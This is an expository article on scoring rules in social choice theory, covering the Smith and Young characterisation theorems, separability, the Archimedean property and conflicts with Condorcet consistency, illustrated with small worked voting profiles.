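# Scoring rules as social welfare functions: the theorems of Smith and Young, and whether higher positions must earn more points

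## Ballots, points and collective rankings

A scoring rule is a method for combining many people's rankings of the same options into one collective ranking. Each voter lists the options from best to worst, each position on the list carries a fixed number of points, and the options finish in the order of their total points. Plurality voting, where only first places count, and the Borda count, where the points fall by one with each step down the list, are both scoring rules. Scoring rules belong to social choice theory, which largely works by stating conditions and proving which collective decision procedures meet them. Smith (1973), in *Aggregation of Preferences with Variable Electorate*, and Young (1974), in *A Note on Preference Aggregation*, proved that scoring rules are the only ways of combining rankings that meet a short list of conditions.

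### Profiles, rankings and winners

Social choice theorists call the options alternatives. These may be candidates, policies or verdicts, and the theory assumes only that their number, m, is fixed and finite. A ballot ranks all m alternatives without ties. There are m! possible ballots (m factorial, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to m), so three alternatives a, b and c allow six. The string "abc" stands for the ballot with a first, b second and c third. A profile is a list of ballots, one for each voter.

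A *social welfare function* is a rule that turns every profile into one collective ranking, with ties allowed. The ranking must be transitive, meaning that if a finishes at least as high as b, and b at least as high as c, then a finishes at least as high as c. Pairwise majority voting is not a social welfare function once there are three alternatives and three voters, because majorities can then prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a. A *social choice function* turns every profile into a non-empty set of winners and does not rank the losers.

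Everyday voting methods are usually of the winner-picking type. As Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, points out, plurality voting in British or American elections only determines who wins, and becomes a social welfare function when the first-place totals rank all the candidates. Kenneth Arrow, the economist who introduced social welfare functions around 1950, regarded the full ranking as a contingency plan: if the top alternative turns out not to be feasible, society can move to the next. Some later work uses a third type of rule, the *social preference function*, whose outcome is a non-empty set of strict rankings. (Young's 1975 article uses that phrase for what is here a social welfare function, a possible source of confusion for anyone who goes back to the original.)

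### Nine voters, three point vectors

A scoring rule is fixed by its point vector s = (s1, s2, ..., sm), where s1 is the number of points for a first place, s2 for a second place, and so on to sm for a last place. Three vectors come up again and again. For three alternatives they are

- plurality, (1, 0, 0): one point for a first place, nothing otherwise;
- the Borda count, (2, 1, 0): one point for each alternative ranked below;
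- antiplurality, (1, 1, 0): one point for any place except the last, so that each voter in effect votes against one alternative.

With m alternatives, the scoring vector is (1, 0, ..., 0) for plurality, (m − 1, m − 2, ..., 1, 0) for the Borda count and (1, ..., 1, 0) for antiplurality.

Suppose four of nine voters cast the ballot abc, three cast bca and two cast cba. Any scoring rule can be applied to this profile using only the alternatives' position counts, which are the number of times each alternative appears in each position. For example, b is first on the three bca ballots, second on the other six and last on none.

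| Alternative | First places | Second places | Third places | Plurality total | Borda total | Antiplurality total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| b | 3 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 12 | 9 |
| c | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 5 |

Each total is the sum of the position counts, each multiplied by the points for that position. Under the Borda count, b gets 3 × 2 + 6 × 1 = 12 points. The same nine ballots give three different collective rankings, depending only on the points: a, b, c under plurality; b, a, c under the Borda count; and b, c, a under antiplurality.

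The effect has been known since the eighteenth century. In *On elections by ballot*, a memoir for the year 1781, the French academician Jean-Charles de Borda constructed a profile of 21 voters in which plurality ranks three candidates A, B, C with 8, 7 and 6 votes, while his own method ranks them C, B, A. He attributed A's plurality win to B and C splitting the votes of the 13 electors who preferred either one to A, a preference that ballots listing only a first choice do not record.

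### Only the relative gaps matter

Different point vectors can define the same rule. Adding 1 to every entry of s gives each alternative one extra point from each of the nine voters, because every alternative appears exactly once on every ballot. All three totals rise by nine, so the ranking does not change. Multiplying every entry by a positive number multiplies every total by that number, which also preserves the ranking, while a negative multiplier reverses it. In general, for any α > 0 and any β, the vector with entries αs1 + β, ..., αsm + β defines the same rule as s.

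Borda's memoir already contains this idea. He assigned merit a to the last position, a + b to the one above and a + 2b to the first, and remarked that a and b "can be any that one will wish". Setting both to 1, he used the points (3, 2, 1) and found totals of 37, 42 and 47 for his candidates A, B and C. Later in the memoir he added up the votes each candidate would receive in separate two-way contests, which amounts to using (2, 1, 0), and found 16, 21 and 26. Each total is lower by 21, the number of electors, so the differences between the candidates are the same. Modern software also uses shifted points that leave the ranking unchanged. For example, the documentation of the voting package pref_voting lists antiplurality with −1 for a last place and 0 everywhere else. In the nine-voter example this gives a, b and c totals of −5, 0 and −4, each nine below the figure in the table.

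A scoring rule depends on the relative size of the gaps between neighbouring positions. With three alternatives there are two gaps, s1 − s2 and s2 − s3. Their ratio is 1 : 0 for plurality, 1 : 1 for the Borda count and 0 : 1 for antiplurality. If every gap is zero, all positions earn the same points and every profile ends in a complete tie. This degenerate scoring rule, called the constant rule, recurs in the theorems.

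Any vector for three alternatives whose first place earns more than its last can be rescaled to the form (1, t, 0). The three classic rules are plurality, with t = 0, the Borda count, with t = 1/2, and antiplurality, with t = 1. In the example, a then has 4 points, b has 3 + 6t and c has 2 + 3t, so b overtakes a when t passes 1/6, and c overtakes a when t passes 2/3. The choice of points therefore affects the ranking, and Borda offered an argument for his. Nothing on the ballot indicates whether the voter thinks the second candidate is closer in merit to the first or to the third, so in his view there is no reason to make one gap larger than the other. This argument concerns only the relative size of the gaps and takes for granted that a higher position reflects more merit.

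### Treating voters alike and alternatives alike

Smith and Young started from conditions on a rule, not from points. Two of these conditions concern equal treatment.

*Anonymity* means that the outcome stays the same if two voters exchange ballots. An anonymous rule therefore depends only on how many voters cast each of the m! possible ballots. With the six ballots listed in the order abc, acb, bac, bca, cab, cba, the nine-voter profile can be written as (4, 0, 0, 3, 0, 2). A Borda count that gave some voters' points more weight than others' would violate anonymity.

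*Neutrality* means that the names of the alternatives do not matter. If we swap two alternatives on every ballot, they swap places in the outcome. Swapping a and c in the example gives four ballots cba, three bac and two abc, and the Borda ranking changes from b, a, c to b, c, a. A rule that gives the status quo bonus points violates neutrality. Every scoring rule is both anonymous and neutral, because it applies one vector to all voters and all alternatives. A rule with both properties is called *symmetric*.

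Symmetry alone determines the outcome for some profiles. Suppose three voters cast abc, bca and cab, and some symmetric social welfare function puts a strictly above b. If we rename a as b, b as c and c as a, neutrality requires the rule to put b strictly above c. But the renaming only shuffles the three ballots among the voters, so by anonymity the original outcome must also have b strictly above c. Repeating the step puts c strictly above a, which makes the collective ranking cyclic, and that is impossible. The same argument excludes b strictly above a, so a and b tie, and by renaming once more all three tie. Maskin uses this argument in his characterisation of the Borda count, and the proofs to come rely heavily on similar arguments in which symmetry forces a tie.

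### One rule for every electorate

Arrow's framework fixes the set of people in advance. There are n individuals, and a social welfare function depends only on their n rankings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* notes that majority rule among two people and majority rule among three are therefore formally different functions. It counts this as a potential disadvantage, because the definition does not settle how a rule extends to a larger group. The same encyclopedia's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) points out that recurring elections, with a new body of voters each time, do not fit directly into the framework either.

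Smith wrote that his approach differed from earlier work chiefly in asking for a procedure that works for all sizes of the voting population, "rather than for a fixed population, given in advance". In the version presented in Merlin's (2003) *The axiomatic characterizations of majority voting and scoring rules*, the natural numbers label potential voters, and an electorate is any finite, non-empty set of them. One social welfare function must give a collective ranking for every such electorate and every profile on it. The number of alternatives stays fixed, and a scoring rule for four alternatives needs its own vector, which need not be related to the vector for three. Anonymity is a little stronger in this setting because it also requires two electorates with no member in common to get the same ranking if they cast the same ballots in the same numbers.

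Consider a method that uses plurality when the number of voters is odd and the Borda count when it is even. For any single size of electorate, the method is symmetric and always produces a ranking, and its flaw appears only when electorates of different sizes are compared. Plurality ranks a over b for the nine voters above. If a second group of nine with the same ballots joins them, the method applies the Borda count to all eighteen, and b beats a by 24 points to 16. The method therefore ranks a over b for each group but b over a for the combined electorate. When the size of the electorate can vary, one can state a condition that forbids this, which Smith called separability, and the theorems rest on it.

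### What Arrow's theorem left open

Arrow's impossibility theorem states that, with three or more alternatives, no social welfare function satisfies all four of these conditions. The rule must accept every possible profile. If all voters prefer x to y, the collective ranking must put x above y (the Pareto principle). No voter may be a dictator, meaning one whose preferences always prevail. The collective ranking of x and y must depend only on how each voter ranks x against y (the independence of irrelevant alternatives).

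Scoring rules violate the independence condition. In the example, the Borda count puts b above a, by 12 points to 8. If the four abc voters change their ballots to acb, they still rank a above b, but b loses four points and ties with a at 8. Plurality also violates the condition. If the two cba voters move b to the top, b overtakes a by five first places to four, although every voter still ranks a and b in the same order as before. Scholars disagree about whether this is a serious fault. Maskin argues that Arrow's condition is stricter than necessary, because the position of a third alternative gives some information about how strongly a voter prefers one of the other two.

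Merlin reads Arrow's impossibility theorem as the first characterisation in the field. In his reading, it shows that dictatorship is the only social welfare function that satisfies the Pareto principle and independence, but it does not characterise the methods that people actually use. For two alternatives, Kenneth May had shown in 1952 that simple majority rule is the only anonymous and neutral rule under which extra support for an alternative never hurts it and always breaks a tie in its favour. Nobody had a comparable result for rules based on points with three or more alternatives, and Young gave this gap as his reason for the work. In a passage from his 1975 article that Merlin quotes, he wrote that Arrow's theorem "leaves open the problem of defining what can be done", and he asked for a set of axioms for comparing the merits of the various methods in use.

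Smith and Young's answer was the family of scoring rules. Plurality, the Borda count and antiplurality never give a lower position more points than a higher one, but the definition of a scoring rule allows any real numbers as points. The vector (1, 2, 0), which gives the most points to second place, defines a symmetric social welfare function just as (2, 1, 0) does. Do the conditions that single out the scoring rules also require s1 ≥ s2 ≥ … ≥ sm?

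## Joining two electorates: the separability condition

The theorems of Smith and Young rest mainly on separability, a condition about merging electorates. Smith first stated informally that if each of two bodies of voters prefers candidate A to candidate B, then "the combination of these bodies should prefer A to B". Whether the condition constrains the order of the points depends on its exact wording.

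### The condition for one pair

Take a social welfare function, two alternatives a and b, and two electorates V and W with no voter in common. Let V ∪ W be the electorate containing all the voters of both. Separability covers two cases:

- If a finishes strictly above b in one of the electorates and at least as high as b in the other, then a finishes strictly above b in V ∪ W.
- If a and b tie in V and tie in W, then they tie in V ∪ W.

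Both must hold for every pair of alternatives and every two disjoint electorates. Adding points guarantees this. Write D(V) for a's total minus b's total among the voters in V. Since no voter belongs to both groups,

D(V ∪ W) = D(V) + D(W).

If neither number on the right is negative and at least one is positive, the sum is positive. If both are zero, the sum is zero. The argument does not depend on the order of the points, so the vector (1, 2, 0) satisfies separability for the same reason as (2, 1, 0).

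Separability does not constrain how the combined electorate ranks a pair when the two electorates disagree about it. In the nine-voter example of the previous section, both plurality and the Borda count rank a above b for the four abc voters alone and b above a for the other five alone. For all nine voters, plurality ranks a above b and the Borda count ranks b above a, and both results are compatible with separability.

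### Other names for it

This condition has several names. Merlin lists Young's "consistency", Smith's "separability", and "reinforcement", the term Hervé Moulin and Roger Myerson use. He also includes Fine and Fine's "elimination" (1974), but *Characterizations of scoring methods for preference aggregation*, Chebotarev and Shamis's 1997 survey of more than forty such results, states elimination as a separate condition about removing voters. If a finishes at least as high as b in the whole electorate, and a and b tie in one part of it, then a must finish at least as high as b in the other part. A stronger version replaces the tie with the weaker assumption that b finishes at least as high as a.

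The strong version is the contrapositive of the strict case of separability, since if b finished strictly above a in the other part, the strict case would put b strictly above a in the whole. For a symmetric rule, the strict case also implies the tied case. Suppose a and b tie in V and in W, but a finishes strictly above b in V ∪ W. Add two new groups that cast the same ballots as V and W with a and b exchanged. By neutrality a and b tie in each new group, so by the strict case a stays strictly above b when they join. But exchanging a and b on every ballot of the enlarged electorate only reorders its ballots, so symmetry forces a tie, a contradiction. Strong elimination and separability are therefore equivalent for symmetric rules.

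### Electorates that change nothing

Anonymity and separability together imply that copying an electorate does not change its ranking, a property social choice theorists call homogeneity. Suppose k electorates cast the same ballots in the same numbers. By anonymity they all produce the same ranking, and by separability, applied k − 1 times, their union produces it as well. Only the proportions of the ballots matter, so the profiles (4, 0, 0, 3, 0, 2) and (8, 0, 0, 6, 0, 4) have the same ranking. The method that switched from plurality to the Borda count when the number of voters became even violates homogeneity.

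Next, take an electorate with exactly one voter for each of the m! possible ballots. Exchanging any two alternatives only reshuffles these ballots, so all the alternatives must tie under a symmetric rule. Adding this electorate to any other leaves the ranking unchanged. If a was strictly above b, it stays above b by the strict case of separability, and if they were tied, they stay tied by the tied case. In the nine-voter example under the Borda count, the six extra voters give each alternative six points, so the totals for a, b and c rise from 8, 12 and 7 to 14, 18 and 13.

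The same reasoning covers every electorate that produces a complete tie. One example is the trio abc, bca, cab, where symmetry forces a tie, as the previous section showed. With the pair abc and cba, by contrast, exchanging a and c gives the same two ballots, so a and c must tie, but b may finish anywhere. It finishes last under plurality and first under antiplurality.

Since adding one voter per ballot doesn't change the ranking, one can also subtract one voter per ballot. Doing this to the nine-voter profile, for instance, gives (3, −1, −1, 2, −1, 1), which has the same ranking. Merlin shows that a rule with these properties extends in exactly one way to profiles with negative and fractional numbers of voters. Such electorates have no political meaning, but they make profiles points in a vector space, so the proofs can use geometry.

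### Separability and Arrow's independence condition

Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives, like separability, concerns one pair of alternatives at a time. It requires that if each voter orders a and b the same way in two profiles, the collective order of a and b is also the same in both. Separability instead compares two electorates with their union. It allows the position of a third alternative to affect the collective order of a and b, provided that the effect adds up across voters.

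The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives an example in which seven voters rank four alternatives, a, b, c and x, using the Borda points (3, 2, 1, 0). At first everyone ranks x last. Then four voters move x up, and nobody changes the relative order of a, b and c.

| Voters | First ballot | a's lead over b, per ballot | Second ballot | a's lead over b, per ballot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
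| 3 | abcx | +1 | abcx | +1 |
| 2 | bcax | −2 | bcxa | −3 |
| 2 | cabx | +1 | cxab | +1 |
| Total lead | | +1 | | −1 |

The totals for a, b and c are 15, 14 and 13 at first, and 11, 12 and 13 afterwards, so the order of the three is reversed. Between a and b, the change comes entirely from two voters who rank b above a and moved x between them. A Borda ballot adds to the lead of one alternative over another the number of steps between them, and a third alternative can add a step, so the Borda count violates independence. Separability holds in both profiles, because however the seven voters are divided, the leads in the two parts add up to the lead in the whole.

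Majority voting satisfies both conditions for each pair of alternatives, because majority margins add up across electorates just as points do and depend only on how each voter orders the two alternatives. But the pairwise results need not form a ranking.

Chebotarev and Shamis argue that conditions about merging electorates suit ranked ballots better than independence does. If we split a profile by voters, we can recover the original by combining the two lists of ballots. Splitting it by alternatives loses information, because knowing that a voter prefers a to b, and c to d, does not tell us whether the ballot was abcd or cdab. If voters reported numerical utilities instead, we could recombine the two halves, and they consider independence much better suited to that setting.

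### Elimination in rounds

Many familiar voting methods use points but violate separability. They remove the alternative with the fewest points from all ballots, recompute the totals, and repeat. The collective ranking is the reverse of the order of elimination. With plurality points, this method is instant runoff voting, also known as the single transferable vote. With antiplurality points it is Coombs' rule, and with Borda points it is Baldwin's rule.

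Ten voters, in an example again taken from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, cast three ballots abc, three bca, three cab and one cba. Coombs' rule eliminates a first, because a has four last places and b and c have three each, and b then beats c by 6 to 4. A second group of five voters casts two ballots abc and three bac. All five put c last, so c is eliminated and b beats a by 3 to 2. Coombs' rule therefore ranks b above a in both groups. When the groups are combined, however, c has eight last places and is eliminated first, and a then beats b by 8 to 7.

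Here the merger changed which alternative went out first. Goto and Nakada (2026), in *Recursive Borda Aggregation*, show that separability can fail even when the same alternative goes out first. Their first group has twelve voters, four each for bac, cba and acb, and symmetry forces a complete tie. The second has six voters: three abc, one cab and two bca. The Borda totals for a, b and c in the second group are 7, 7 and 4, so c goes out, and a beats b by 4 to 2. In the union c still goes out first, with 16 points against 19 each for a and b, but now b beats a by 10 to 8. This happens because the first group prefers b to a by 8 to 4 once c is gone. Goto and Nakada use this example to prove that no rule in a broad class of repeated Borda eliminations is separable.

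Elimination rules can also harm an alternative when voters raise it. Suppose seventeen voters cast six ballots abc, five cab, four bca and two bac under instant runoff. The first-place totals for a, b and c are 6, 6 and 5, so c is eliminated and a beats b by 11 to 6. If the two bac voters move a to the top, the first-place totals become 8, 4 and 5, so b is eliminated instead and c beats a by 9 to 8. Instant runoff is therefore not monotonic, even though plurality scoring never gives a lower position more points than a higher one. Freeman, Brill and Conitzer, in *On the Axiomatic Characterization of Runoff Voting Rules* (2014), credit Smith with the proof that no elimination rule of this kind is monotonic.

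Smith devoted the last two sections of the 1973 paper to such "runoff" systems. He found that they satisfy only very weak forms of separability and monotonicity. He knew of no other procedures that satisfy these weak forms, but thought that the forms probably do not characterise runoff systems. According to the abstract, he obtained no equivalent of his result for point systems.

Forty years later Freeman and colleagues supplied a characterization for social preference functions. One condition requires that once the last-placed alternative is removed, the same rule ranks the others as before. The other is a form of separability restricted to last place: if the sets of alternatives that two electorates place last overlap, the combined electorate must place exactly the shared ones last. Together with symmetry and a continuity condition, these single out elimination by points. The proof applies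 the Smith–Young theorem for winner sets to the set of alternatives placed last, then repeats the step. Like that theorem, the result does not require higher positions to earn more points. Freeman and colleagues note this, and that it leaves them with "some unintuitive rules".

Boehmer, Bredereck and Peters (2022), in *Rank Aggregation Using Scoring Rules*, adapted the proof to the mirror-image procedure, which repeatedly removes the top scorer and fills the collective ranking from above. They also stated that all these methods satisfy reinforcement for whole rankings, meaning that if two electorates share some output rankings, their union produces exactly the shared ones. Lederer's *Characterizations of Sequential Scoring Rules in Rank Aggregation* shows that this is wrong. The sequential rules satisfy the condition only where every output ranking of one electorate is also an output ranking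 of the other. Lederer also doubts that the condition on last places has much appeal of its own, and characterises instant runoff without it, using instead the weaker reinforcement condition and a requirement that an alternative with more than 1/m of the first places never finishes last.

### The conflict with majority rule

The main objection to separability is that it is incompatible with majority rule. A *Condorcet winner* is an alternative that beats every other in head-to-head majority votes. Many theorists think it should come first when one exists. The Marquis de Condorcet, Borda's contemporary and critic, gave this profile in 1785: 30 voters for abc, 1 for acb, 29 for bac, 10 for bca, 10 for cab and 1 for cba. Of these 81 voters, 41 prefer a to b and 60 prefer a to c, so a is the Condorcet winner.

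The position counts are 31 first, 39 second and 11 third places for a, and 39, 31 and 11 for b. The third places cancel, and b's total minus a's total is

(39 − 31)s1 + (31 − 39)s2 = 8(s1 − s2).

Whenever first place earns more than second, b finishes above a, whatever the value of s3. A scoring rule can put candidate a strictly first only if second place earns more than first.

Allowing unordered points does not help, even with a single voter. If that voter's ballot is abc, then a is the Condorcet winner, but a rule with s2 > s1 ranks b above a, and a rule with s1 = s2 ties them. So no scoring rule, whatever the order of its points, always puts the Condorcet winner alone in first place. Antiplurality fails even if the Condorcet winner is allowed to share first place. With two voters ranking abc and one ranking bca, it gives b three points and a, the Condorcet winner, only two. In 1974, Peter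 Fishburn extended Condorcet's observation by showing that, for any number m ≥ 3 of alternatives, there is a profile in which at least m − 2 of them outscore the Condorcet winner under every strictly decreasing vector.

The conflict does not depend on points. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a proof for winner sets, due to William Zwicker, that also works for rankings. Suppose six voters cast two ballots each of abc, bca and cab, and three more cast one abc and two bac. By symmetry, a, b and c must tie in the six-voter electorate, so separability requires all nine voters together to produce the same ranking as the three. Among the three, b is the Condorcet winner. Among the nine, a is the Condorcet winner, beating both b and c by 5 to 4. No symmetric and separable social welfare function can therefore rank the Condorcet winner first in both electorates.

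A rule that always ranks the Condorcet winner first must therefore give up separability for pairs. Baldwin's rule, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the lowest Borda total, is one such rule. A Condorcet winner gets more than half the votes in each head-to-head contest, and its Borda total is the sum of those votes, so its total is above average and it is never eliminated. Goto and Nakada credit Smith with showing that, among rules that eliminate candidates by points, only those based on Borda points never eliminate a Condorcet winner. Kemeny's rule selects whole rankings and satisfies a version of the merging condition that applies to them.

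Very small electorates provide some exceptions. Berga, Correa-Lopera and Moreno (2019), in *Condorcet consistent scoring rules and single-peakedness*, study odd numbers of voters with *single-peaked* ballots, where the alternatives lie along a line and each voter likes them less the further they are on either side of a favourite point. They require only that the Condorcet winner be among the top scorers, and set first place to 1 point and last place to 0. With three voters, the rules that pass are those that give every position in between the same score, at most 1/2, except that with four alternatives the two middle scores may differ as long as second place earns at most 1/2. With five voters, the only rule that passes is (1, 1/3, 0), for three alternatives. With seven or more voters, no scoring rule passes.

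Berga and colleagues cite Fishburn for the claim that, with unrestricted ballots, every scoring rule fails for any odd number of voters, but plurality is an exception when there are three voters and three alternatives. No rival of the Condorcet winner can then have two first places, since the two voters who ranked the rival first would outvote the winner head to head. So either each alternative has one first place or the Condorcet winner has at least two, and plurality ranks the Condorcet winner first or tied for first. Smith's framework requires a rule to work for electorates of every size, so none of these exceptions helps a rule there.

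### Replies in defence of separability

The best-known reply, by the mathematician Donald Saari, starts from the same 81 voters and divides them into three groups.

| Ballot | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | All voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| abc | 10 | 0 | 20 | 30 |
| acb | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| bac | 0 | 1 | 28 | 29 |
| bca | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| cab | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| cba | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Majority margin of a over b | +10 | −1 | −8 | +1 |

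The first two groups are cycles in which each alternative occupies each position equally often. Saari holds that the opinions within each group cancel out, so the remaining 48 voters should decide the outcome. These voters prefer b to a by 28 to 20, and all put c last. The majority for a in the full electorate comes from the first group.

The cancellation is a theorem for symmetric and separable rules, which must declare a complete tie in each cycle and then ignore it. It is less conclusive as an argument against majority rule. The voters in the first group prefer a to b by 20 to 10, and a defender of Condorcet can argue that this preference should count even though the group has no overall favourite. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki proved that no method that always elects the Condorcet winner can ignore cycles in this way. The two sides disagree about whether a pair of alternatives can be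 judged apart from the rest of the ballot, and separability and Arrow's independence differ on the same question.

Separability reduces the question to the 48 voters left after cancellation, but Saari's conclusion also requires first place to earn more points than second. Among those voters, b leads a by 28s1 + 20s2 − (20s1 + 28s2) = 8(s1 − s2), the same margin as before cancellation. Under (1, 2, 0), a therefore still wins.

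A second defence of separability cites the defects of methods that lack it. A method that always elects the Condorcet winner can reject a candidate who ties for first in one district and wins the other outright, as happens to b in the nine-voter argument. Moulin proved in 1988 that, with four or more alternatives, every such method also suffers from the *no-show paradox*, in which some voters get a result they prefer by staying at home. Instant runoff suffers from it too. Suppose eleven voters cast four ballots abc, three bca, one cab and three cba. Candidate b is eliminated first, and c beats a by 7 to 4. If two of the abc voters stay at home, a is eliminated first and b beats c by 5 to 4, which the two absentees prefer.

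Separability comes close to ruling this out. Suppose a finishes first without a voter who prefers a to b. If the rule also ranks a above b when applied to this voter's ballot alone, the strict case of separability keeps a above b when the voter joins, so b cannot take first place. But the argument needs the rule to reproduce a lone voter's ballot, which separability does not guarantee. Under the points (1, 2, 0), a single bac voter gives a two points and b one, so a finishes first. If two abc voters join, b overtakes a by 5 points to 4, although both new voters prefer a to b.

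## Smith's theorem: point systems and generalised point systems

Any rule that adds up points is separable. Conversely, Smith's 1973 paper shows that every neutral and separable social welfare function ranks by adding up points, but in some of these functions certain points are too small for any positive real number to represent. A further condition, the Archimedean property, excludes these functions.

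### Four properties

Smith examined four desirable properties of social welfare functions. Two of them, neutrality and separability, have appeared already. The third, monotonicity, means that raising an alternative on a ballot never harms it in the outcome. Smith explained the fourth, the Archimedean property, as meaning roughly that a large enough group of voters with any given mix of preferences prevails over any other group of fixed size.

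A *copy* of an electorate V is a group of new voters who cast the same ballots as V in the same numbers. Suppose a finishes strictly above b in V. The Archimedean property requires that for every electorate W there is a number N such that a finishes strictly above b whenever N or more copies of V join W. W may be huge and unanimous for b, but it stays fixed as copies of V are added.

Every point system has this property. If a leads b by d points in V, and b leads a by w points in W, then a leads b by nd − w points in n copies of V joined to W. This lead is positive once n exceeds w/d. In the nine-voter example, the Borda count puts b ahead of a by 12 points to 8. Among a hundred voters who all cast abc, a leads b by 100 points, so adding 25 copies of the nine voters produces a tie and adding 26 puts b ahead. The property is named after the principle, associated with Archimedes, that enough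 copies of a short length exceed any longer one.

### The theorem

Smith's main result has two parts:

- A social welfare function is neutral and separable if and only if it is a *generalised point system*, which ranks by one point vector, breaks ties by a second, breaks the remaining ties by a third, and so on.
- It is also Archimedean if and only if it is a *point system*, which uses a single vector.

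Neither statement requires monotonicity, so the vector (1, 2, 0) defines a point system just as (2, 1, 0) does. Smith treated monotonicity separately and found that these procedures are monotonic exactly when the points run in the natural order, from highest to lowest.

It is easy to check that ranking by points guarantees the properties, but the converse is hard to prove. Smith warned that the proof requires familiarity with least upper bounds of sets of real numbers and with bases of vector spaces. Merlin prefers the proof Young published a year later, finding it shorter and clearer.

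According to Chebotarev and Shamis, Fine and Fine (1974) found the same two levels when they allowed ties on the ballots, obtaining a "transfinite point ordering" and then, after adding the Archimedean property, an ordinary point ordering. The usual modern statement covers only the second level. Lackner and Skowron (2017), in *Consistent Approval-Based Multi-Winner Rules*, describe the scoring rules as the only social welfare functions that satisfy symmetry, consistency and continuity (the last two are Young's names for separability and the Archimedean property).

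Much of the theorem's strength comes from applying separability to each pair of alternatives. Lederer (2024), in *Bivariate Scoring Rules*, proved a variant for social preference functions, whose outcomes are sets of strict rankings. There the merging condition applies to whole rankings, and Kemeny's rule satisfies it too, so Lederer needed a second condition to single out the scoring rules. This condition, *agenda consistency*, requires the winning rankings for a smaller set of alternatives to be those for the larger set with the other alternatives deleted. For example, if abcd is the only winning ranking for four alternatives, acd must be the only one for a, c and d. Lederer remarks that the two conditions together have consequences similar to those of separability.

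### Where anonymity enters

Smith's list of properties omits anonymity. Chebotarev and Shamis also list only neutrality and the merging condition for Smith's theorem, though they include anonymity for Young's theorem on winner sets. But Smith's theorem is false unless all voters count equally. Suppose a committee uses plurality voting, except that a first place earns three points on the chair's ballot and one point on any other. This method is neutral, and it is separable because the totals add up when two electorates merge. If the chair casts abc and two other members cast bca, a beats b by 3 points to 2. If the chair exchanges ballots with one of them, b beats a by 4 to 1. A single point vector applied to every ballot would give the same result both times.

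Smith seems to have built anonymity into the idea of a procedure, since the paper describes voters by their distribution of preferences, which omits who cast which ballot. Myerson (1995), in *Axiomatic derivation of scoring rules without the ordering assumption*, builds it in explicitly. Voters submit anonymous ballots, so an election result is a list of the number of ballots of each kind. Merlin instead states anonymity as a separate condition.

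Some characterisations do not need to assume anonymity. Young's 1974 theorem on the Borda count does not list it as a condition, but requires a complete tie whenever every pairwise majority vote is tied. The chair's extra weight violates this requirement when the chair casts abc and one other member casts cba.

### Points with infinitesimal parts

Smith described generalised point systems as, roughly, point systems that allow infinitesimal points. An infinitesimal ε is a positive quantity smaller than every positive fraction. The total x + yε is greater than x′ + y′ε if x > x′, or if x = x′ and y > y′.

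With three alternatives, the points (1, ε, 0) therefore rank by number of first places and use second places only to break ties. In the nine-voter example the totals for a, b and c are 4, 3 + 6ε and 2 + 3ε, which gives the plurality ranking a, b, c. With an ordinary number t in place of ε, b overtakes a once t passes 1/6, but b stays behind a with ε because an infinitesimal is smaller than every positive real number.

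Longer chains work the same way. Ranking by a vector s¹, then breaking ties by s² and any remaining ties by s³, is equivalent to using the single list of points s¹ + εs² + ε²s³, where ε² is infinitesimal even compared with ε. Young called such a rule a "composite scoring function".

### One voter against any number of copies

An example of Young's shows how these rules violate the Archimedean property. Under the points (1, ε, 0), let one voter cast acb and another cba. Alternatives a and c have one first place each, and c also has a second place, so c wins:

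| Electorate | Total for a | Total for b | Total for c | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| acb, cba | 1 | ε | 1 + ε | c |
| k copies of this pair | k | kε | k + kε | c |
| k copies and one more acb | k + 1 | kε | k + (k + 1)ε | a |

In the last row, a leads c by 1 − (k + 1)ε, which is positive for every k. So even if a million copies of the pair put c above a, one extra voter reverses the result. With a positive real number t in place of ε, the lead is 1 − (k + 1)t, which is negative once k + 1 exceeds 1/t. If t is 1/1000, for instance, c is ahead from the thousandth copy on.

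The rule satisfies all the other conditions. It depends only on position counts and gives every alternative the same points for the same position, so it is anonymous and neutral. For separability, let (p, q) be a's lead over b in first places and in second places. Alternative a finishes above b when p > 0, or when p = 0 and q > 0. Two such pairs add up to another such pair, and adding (0, 0) changes nothing, so both cases of separability hold. The rule is monotonic because raising an alternative never lowers its own total or raises another's.

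Myerson gives a similar example in which voters do not submit full rankings. Each ballot names one alternative in first position and another in second, and second positions break ties. This rule, too, fails only the Archimedean condition.

Merlin shows that the same rule violates continuity, Young's version of the condition. Continuity requires that if a finishes at least as high as b throughout a sequence of profiles that approaches a limit, it also does so in the limit. Suppose n voters cast abc and n − 1 cast bca. For every n, a has more first places than b and finishes above it. As n grows, the proportions of the two groups approach one half each. But when the groups are exactly equal, a and b tie on first places, and b finishes above a because it has all the second places from the abc ballots.

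For symmetric and separable rules, continuity and the Archimedean property are equivalent. Suppose a continuous rule violates the Archimedean property. Then for some profiles V and W, a finishes strictly above b in V, but b finishes at least as high as a when W is combined with any number n of copies of V. Only proportions matter, so the same holds for V plus the fraction 1/n of W. These profiles approach V as n grows, so by continuity b finishes at least as high as a in V, a contradiction. Conversely, by Smith's theorem a rule with the Archimedean property is a point system, and its totals change continuously with the profile.

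### When two chains define the same rule

Adding the same constant to every score in a vector, or multiplying every score by the same positive number, does not change the ranking the vector produces. The same changes to any vector in a chain leave the chain's ranking unchanged, and so does adding any multiple of an earlier vector to a later one. The later vector only affects the ranking of alternatives that tie under all the earlier ones, and the addition changes those alternatives' totals by the same amount.

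With three alternatives, the chain (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) is plurality with ties broken by second places. Adding the first vector to the second once gives (1, 1, 0), and adding it twice gives (2, 1, 0), so breaking the ties by antiplurality or Borda points defines the same rule. Subtracting the first vector five times turns the second into (−5, 1, 0), which penalises first places, but the rule is still the same.

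So the order of the entries in a later vector does not by itself determine whether a rule is monotonic, and one must look at the combined points. For example, breaking plurality ties in favour of the alternative with more last places gives (1, 0, ε). This rule is not monotonic, even though its leading vector is that of plurality, because a last place earns infinitesimally more than a second place.

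With four alternatives, the three tie-breaks are no longer equivalent. Suppose one voter casts cabd and two cast cdba. Neither a nor b has a first place. Counting second places ranks a above b, since a has one and b has none, but the Borda count ranks b above a, by three points to two.

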